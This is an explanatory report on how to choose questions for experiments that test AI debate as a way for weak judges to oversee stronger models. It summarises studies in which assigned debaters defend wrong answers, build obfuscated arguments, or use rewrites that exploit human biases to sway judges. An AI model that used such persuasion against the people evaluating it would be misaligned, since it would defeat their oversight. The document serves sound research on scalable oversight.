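Rerunning the older models on the new version avoids the chain, because all the models then debate the same motions before the same judge. A full rerun of a grid like the one with eleven models would take another 5,500 debates. Three reference models are enough for many purposes, and on 60 motions each new model would need 360 debates against them, including side swaps.

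Comparisons over time require old models to remain available. At least one reference debater, and preferably the judge too, should be a model whose weights anyone can download and keep. If the judge has to change, having the new one score the stored transcripts takes much less computation than rerunning the debates, and it shows how much each model's score changes.

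## When must the question under debate have a known answer?

Suppose the penny motion is balanced, the models swap sides, and model A still wins 70% of its debates. A is evidently good at persuading that judge, but the win rate doesn't show whether its arguments brought the judge closer to the truth, because there is no known answer to check the verdicts against. A could have the same win rate whether it found the considerations that ought to settle the question or distracted the judge from them.

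An experiment needs questions with known answers to show that debate helps a judge answer correctly. Ranking debaters or measuring the effect of speaking last doesn't require them.

### The claim that needs testing

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) makes the best-known claim of this kind. It proposes a way to train AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check directly. Two copies of a model debate a question in front of a person. Each copy states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the person decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each copy for winning. Afterwards the model can answer questions without a debate, because it should have learned to give answers it could defend.

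The proposal rests on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, models trained to win will learn to be honest, even on subjects the judge doesn't understand.

In one of the paper's examples, one debater recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. Bali sounds better to the judge until the first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to know any of this beforehand, but does have to be able to assess the last statement.

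Irving and colleagues make the idea precise with complexity theory. Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are below about a million, and the judge has time to check only one number. The debater must also state the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong, and the opponent picks a wrong one. They divide that half in the same way, and after 20 divisions they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check. In general, with perfect debaters, a judge who makes only quick checks can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

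This theorem assumes that the honest side always finds its best reply and that the judge gets the final check right, so it doesn't show that real debates favour the truth. It can also require far too much computation from the honest side, a problem that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) addressed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* with new rules that keep the amount manageable. Experiments with human debaters revealed another problem, which *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) calls obfuscated arguments. The wrong side can build an argument so long and complicated that the correct side has no short way to rebut it.

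Irving and colleagues treat their central claim as something to test, and they ran a small test with images of handwritten digits. Two programs that could see the digit took turns revealing pixels to a judge that couldn't, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge was a program that recognises digits from a few pixels. It recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels and 88.9% after debates that revealed six pixels. A debated image counted as right only if the honest program could beat all nine possible lies. When the liar didn't have to name its digit in advance, accuracy was 74.4%. Without the correct labels, the researchers could have reported which program won, but not whether the judge had improved.

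### What balance means when one side is right

A motion for ranking debaters should have a side advantage close to zero. When the question has a known answer, however, the experimenter wants to measure the advantage of the correct side. If the setter screened such questions with self-debates and kept only those that each side won equally often, this selection would force the judge's accuracy to 50% and make the result uninformative.

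Both answers must look equally plausible to the judge before the debate starts. The wrong answer must be defensible, because a judge who chooses correctly after one side concedes hasn't shown that they can resist a capable liar. The judge must also be unable to answer the question alone, either because the experimenter hides some of the evidence or because the question is too hard.

The experimenter also has to measure how accurate the judge is without a debate. Suppose a judge is right 88% of the time after debates. If it was right 60% of the time without them, debate raised the log-odds of a correct verdict from 0.4 to 2.0. If it was already right 85% of the time, debate raised them only from 1.7 to 2.0. The judge's accuracy without debate also reflects any prior stance it holds and any answers it memorised in training.

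The judge also needs something to check. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin shows heads if the coin stays hidden.

### How earlier experiments chose their questions

According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Barnes and Christiano's early experiments mostly used simple but counterintuitive physics questions, many of them from the book *Thinking Physics*.

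Later researchers turned to QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, because they could let the debaters read a text and keep it from the judge. The amount they withheld seems to have mattered. In one set of experiments, the judges could look at the story for a short time, and debate didn't significantly improve their accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* hid the story completely and found that debate did help. It attributed the difference partly to hiding the story and partly to longer debates in which the judge could ask questions.

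Khan and colleagues used QuALITY questions about science fiction stories, most of them from the 1950s to the 1970s, which their judges were unlikely to have read. They kept a question only if:

- everyone who had unlimited time to read the story chose the correct answer
- fewer than half of the people who had 45 seconds to read it did so
- all the unhurried readers considered the question answerable and unambiguous
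- those readers said that answering it took some context from the story
- the person who wrote the question agreed with the readers' answer.

Agreement among unhurried readers makes the answer key more reliable, and the failures of hurried readers show that a glance at the story isn't enough to answer the questions. Of the three wrong answers to each question, the researchers used the one that readers had picked as the best distractor, so the wrong side had a plausible position. A story of about 7,000 tokens (roughly 5,000 words) also contains plenty of genuine quotations that seem to support the wrong answer.

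Researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge asks it questions. The assigned answer was correct half the time.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The model judge's 48% accuracy suggests that the selection worked, since the judge got no clue from the answers alone. People's 60% is based on 24 questions and their 88% on 47, so the 28-point gain partly reflects differences between questions. If people's accuracy varied across questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, the 60% would have a standard error of about 6 points, so these differences are unlikely to explain most of the gain.

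Even these filters let through some questions on which the truth was hard to demonstrate. Khan and colleagues read every debate in which a person chose the wrong answer. In 67% of them, the correct side had used evidence poorly, usually by choosing the wrong quotations. In 26%, the correct answer was difficult to show with quotations at all, and in 14% the story only implied it. (Some debates had several problems.)

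The same researchers also tried ten standard tests without a hidden text, with one model serving as both debaters and the judge. Debate did worse than simpler methods on nine of them. On tests such as MMLU, the debaters found it hard to write a persuasive proof of a wrong answer and often conceded. An experimenter who ignored these concessions might credit debate with exposing lies that no debater had seriously defended.

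Kenton and colleagues ran a broader comparison on nine sets of 128 questions. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. The others, on subjects including mathematics, logic and science, had no hidden text. The researchers paired each correct answer with a wrong one drawn at random, which is quicker than finding the best distractor but will sometimes produce an answer few people would believe.

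When judges could not read the article, debate helped all but the weakest of them, though never as much as letting them read it. When nothing was hidden, debate gave little or no help to judges weaker than the debaters. A judge as strong as the debaters did worse after text-only debates than when answering alone. Much of the benefit on reading questions may therefore come from giving the judge missing facts rather than from exposing bad reasoning.

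Debate beat consultancy throughout, but Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) repeats this caveat in its summary of the research. The debating model got 88% of the hidden-article questions right when it answered them itself, so a judge who always trusted an adviser free to choose its own answer would be right 88% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge who always trusted the consultant.

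### Coding problems and visual puzzles

In 2026, Elasky and Nakasako let the debaters choose their own positions and let the judge rule that both were right or both were wrong. The questions came from BigCodeBench+, a set of programming tasks with automatic tests, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few coloured grids. GPT-5-mini debated with the weaker GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B debated with Qwen3-4B as judge. Depending on the format, the judge saw either two solutions or one solution with a critic's comments.

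The judge's verdicts were less accurate after debate than after consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, about the same in four and more accurate in one. Showing the judge the proposed solutions without speeches worked at least as well as either format in nearly every case.

The worst failures came when both solutions were wrong. On the programming tasks with the GPT-5 models, the judge was right in 11% of these cases after debate and 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that when two confident debaters answer each other's objections, the judge concludes that one of them must be right. In the reading experiments, that conclusion was always correct, because the researchers supplied one right answer and one wrong one. A question set built that way can't reveal this weakness, however carefully the setter picks the wrong answers.

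The difficulty of the questions also mattered. Both GPT-5-mini debaters solved the task in 82% of the programming debates, which left few mistakes for a debate to expose, and in 44% of the puzzle debates. Debate beat consultancy only on the puzzles, in the one-solution format, when each debater wrote four versions of every speech and used the best. The judge was then right 80.1% of the time after debate and 75.0% after consultancy. With one version of each speech, the judge was right 72.6% of the time after debate and 78.0% after consultancy.

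The answer key also needed work. Of the 1,140 original programming tasks, 171 had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous instructions. A correct program that fails a broken test counts as wrong, so a judge who rightly approves it gets no credit. Repairing the set raised the judge's accuracy by 20 to 25 points, several times the 5-point advantage from debate on the puzzles. The debates often revealed these faults, so a pilot round can help clean a question set even if the debates don't help the judge.

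The same two researchers and a third author obtained better results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They looked for the hardest tasks with automatically checkable answers and chose 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI. One model solves the problem and defends its solution, then a critic responds and is free to agree or disagree. The judge sees the whole problem and decides whether the solution is correct. The consultancy condition has no critic, and the solver defends its own answer, which is a fairer comparison than forcing it to argue for a wrong one.

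The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. If 74% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is right 74% of the time but gets a macro-F1 of 43 out of 100.

| Questions | Debater and judge | Solved by debater alone | Solved by judge alone | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
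| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The largest Qwen model's gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 with simpler instructions but was still significant. The two gains near zero were not significant.

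On the programming problems, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Where debate didn't help, the critic and the judge were about equally good at spotting mistakes. The benefit wasn't largest where the debater was much better than the judge at solving the problems. The first Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair had almost the same gap in solving ability, about nine points, but only the Qwen judge benefited.

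The researchers present this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. It still suggests a small test before a large experiment. The critic and the judge can each label a sample of solutions as correct or incorrect, and if they do equally well, the experimenter can look for harder questions or a different pair of models.

The two projects used different models, tasks and instructions, so comparing them can't show why debate did better in the second. The comparison does show that one set of programming problems isn't enough to test a claim as broad as "debate helps with code".

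### Invented worlds and detective stories

A setter can ensure that a judge knows nothing about the subject by inventing it. In August 2026, an independent experimenter published debates about three fictional continents, each with a page of history and politics written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each of the 106 questions had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could read the page, held three debates on each question. The judge couldn't read the page but could use a fact-checking model to check whether it supported particular statements.

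With no fact checks, a judge of the same size as the debaters chose the wrong side in 1.9% of debates. Its error rate rose to 8.8% when it was allowed one check and 9.4% with two, then fell to 5.3% with five. With 20 checks, it made no mistakes in 39 debates. A smaller judge's error rate rose from 18.6% with no checks to 26.1% with two.

Some checks went wrong because of the fact-checker. The judge once asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty without dispute. The text said the government had paid but didn't mention a dispute either way, and the fact-checker answered "no", which made the honest side look unreliable. In other debates, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest side and then trusted that side more.

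A judge that knows nothing about a world and still chooses correctly in 98% of debates may be picking up clues from the way the answers are written. In the example question, the correct answer gives a year and a percentage, while the wrong answer contains no figures. The experimenter didn't report how often the judge was right after seeing only the question and the two answers, so it is unclear how much the debates contributed. The error rate also started at only 1.9%, so it could not fall by much.

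Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues used detective stories instead, because both debaters have the same evidence and the story's author has said who did it. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story had been most inclined to blame, so the wrong answer was defensible.

The researchers wrote one plain debate for each of the four stories, then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias in human judgement: anchoring on early information, overlooking fallacies, trusting jargon or preferring longer arguments. They did this for each bias on the culprit's side and on the rival's, writing two versions each time and leaving the other side's speeches unchanged. This produced 68 debates in total.

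These devices moved participants' verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own. The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and moved none the other way. Ordinary jargon or wordiness may therefore have less effect.

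Much of this could have been done with contested motions, since measuring the shift requires knowing only which side used the device. Knowing the culprit also makes it possible to check whether the truth had an advantage to begin with. It had little or none here, because participants were right only about 52% of the time if the correct side spoke first and second equally often. Four stories are too few to say much about debate in general. Every participant also read a debate, so we can't tell whether they would have done better or worse without one.

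### Disputed claims that evidence can settle

People are more likely to have strong feelings about COVID-19 than about a fictional continent, and many claims about COVID-19 have an answer in the scientific literature even though the public disagrees about them. Debates on these claims can be scored against a known answer while still involving the convictions found in contested motions.

The researchers behind *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* took theirs from a dataset that experts had checked against journal articles. They had GPT-4o screen each claim on six points:

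- a false version would be plausible
- the claim would let them test the effect of people's beliefs
- reliable sources could verify it
- its style didn't give the answer away
- it resembled questions that experts really face
- the answer was unlikely to change over time.

A further manual review left 121 claims. One is that homemade cloth masks block airborne bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. This is a good test of belief because someone who strongly supports masks might reject it even though the evidence favours it.

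The judges were 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each judge first said whether a claim was true or false, then took part in a debate or a consultancy and answered again. The table gives their accuracy before and after.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

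Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate with debate (71.1%) than with consultancy (55.9%), but about half of that gap exists because consultancy made them less accurate. For the sceptics, the difference between the formats wasn't statistically significant.

In consultancy, judges made most of their mistakes when the consultant argued for the wrong answer. Of the judges who started with the correct answer and met such a consultant, 51% changed their minds, compared with 75% of those who started with the wrong answer and met a consultant arguing for the correct one. Even without an opponent, consultants were somewhat more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, but not by enough to make up for arguing for the wrong one half the time.

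Before any debate, the sceptics were only 2 to 4 points less accurate than the mainstream group, so their general views on COVID-19 had little effect on their answers. The claims may have been less divisive than the subject. To test whether debate can overcome strong convictions, a setter should check each claim separately and keep those on which the two groups' initial answers differ widely. The researchers also tested model judges on claims about climate change, a similarly divisive subject.

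A contested motion often contains claims of this type. "The penny should stay in circulation" has no agreed answer, but economists can use records of prices and purchases to investigate the claim "Rounding cost Canadian shoppers money after Canada withdrew its penny". The narrower claim doesn't settle the motion, since someone could accept that shoppers lost a little and still want to abolish the coin. Debates on the narrower claim would at least show whether the judge can recognise the better evidence on one disputed point.

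### Are these the right questions to test?

A question with a known answer doesn't need a debate to settle it. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for questions that people can't check, such as whether a model's complicated plan is safe. For such questions, the evidence may be scattered, both answers may be wrong, and the judge may have to weigh one value against another. Irving and colleagues concede that a reader could believe debate works for telling a cat from a dog and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. Khan and colleagues likewise limit their findings to debates in which the judge can verify quotations, because otherwise the wrong side could make up a story.

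Contested motions look more like those cases, but they don't help test the proposal. If judges change their minds on 40 of 100 policy motions after hearing a debate, we can't count how many of those changes were improvements. Using an expert panel's majority view as the answer key doesn't avoid the problem. If the experts disagree, their majority may be wrong, and if they agree for good reasons, the motion wasn't contested among informed people.

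The objection weakens good results more than bad ones. Debate's success on questions about science fiction stories gives only modest support for trusting it on a safety plan. But if a judge approves faulty programs because two models argued confidently about them, it would be reckless to rely on that judge where nobody can run a test. A bad result can still come from a bad question set, such as one with broken tests or wrong answers that nobody could defend, so it's worth ruling that out first.

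Researchers can make known-answer questions more like the disputes they care about. They can show the judge all the evidence and rely on the problem itself being hard, allow for both answers being wrong, or choose claims that people feel strongly about. Irving and colleagues suggest picking a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased and checking whether longer debates reduce the bias. So far, debate has helped most consistently when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see, which is the arrangement least like a moral or political dispute.

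Contested motions can still expose an unreliable judge. If a verdict changes when the experimenter swaps the debaters' labels or adds jargon to one side's speeches, something other than the merits of the case is affecting it. Passing such a test proves much less, since a judge who always chose CON would also pass.
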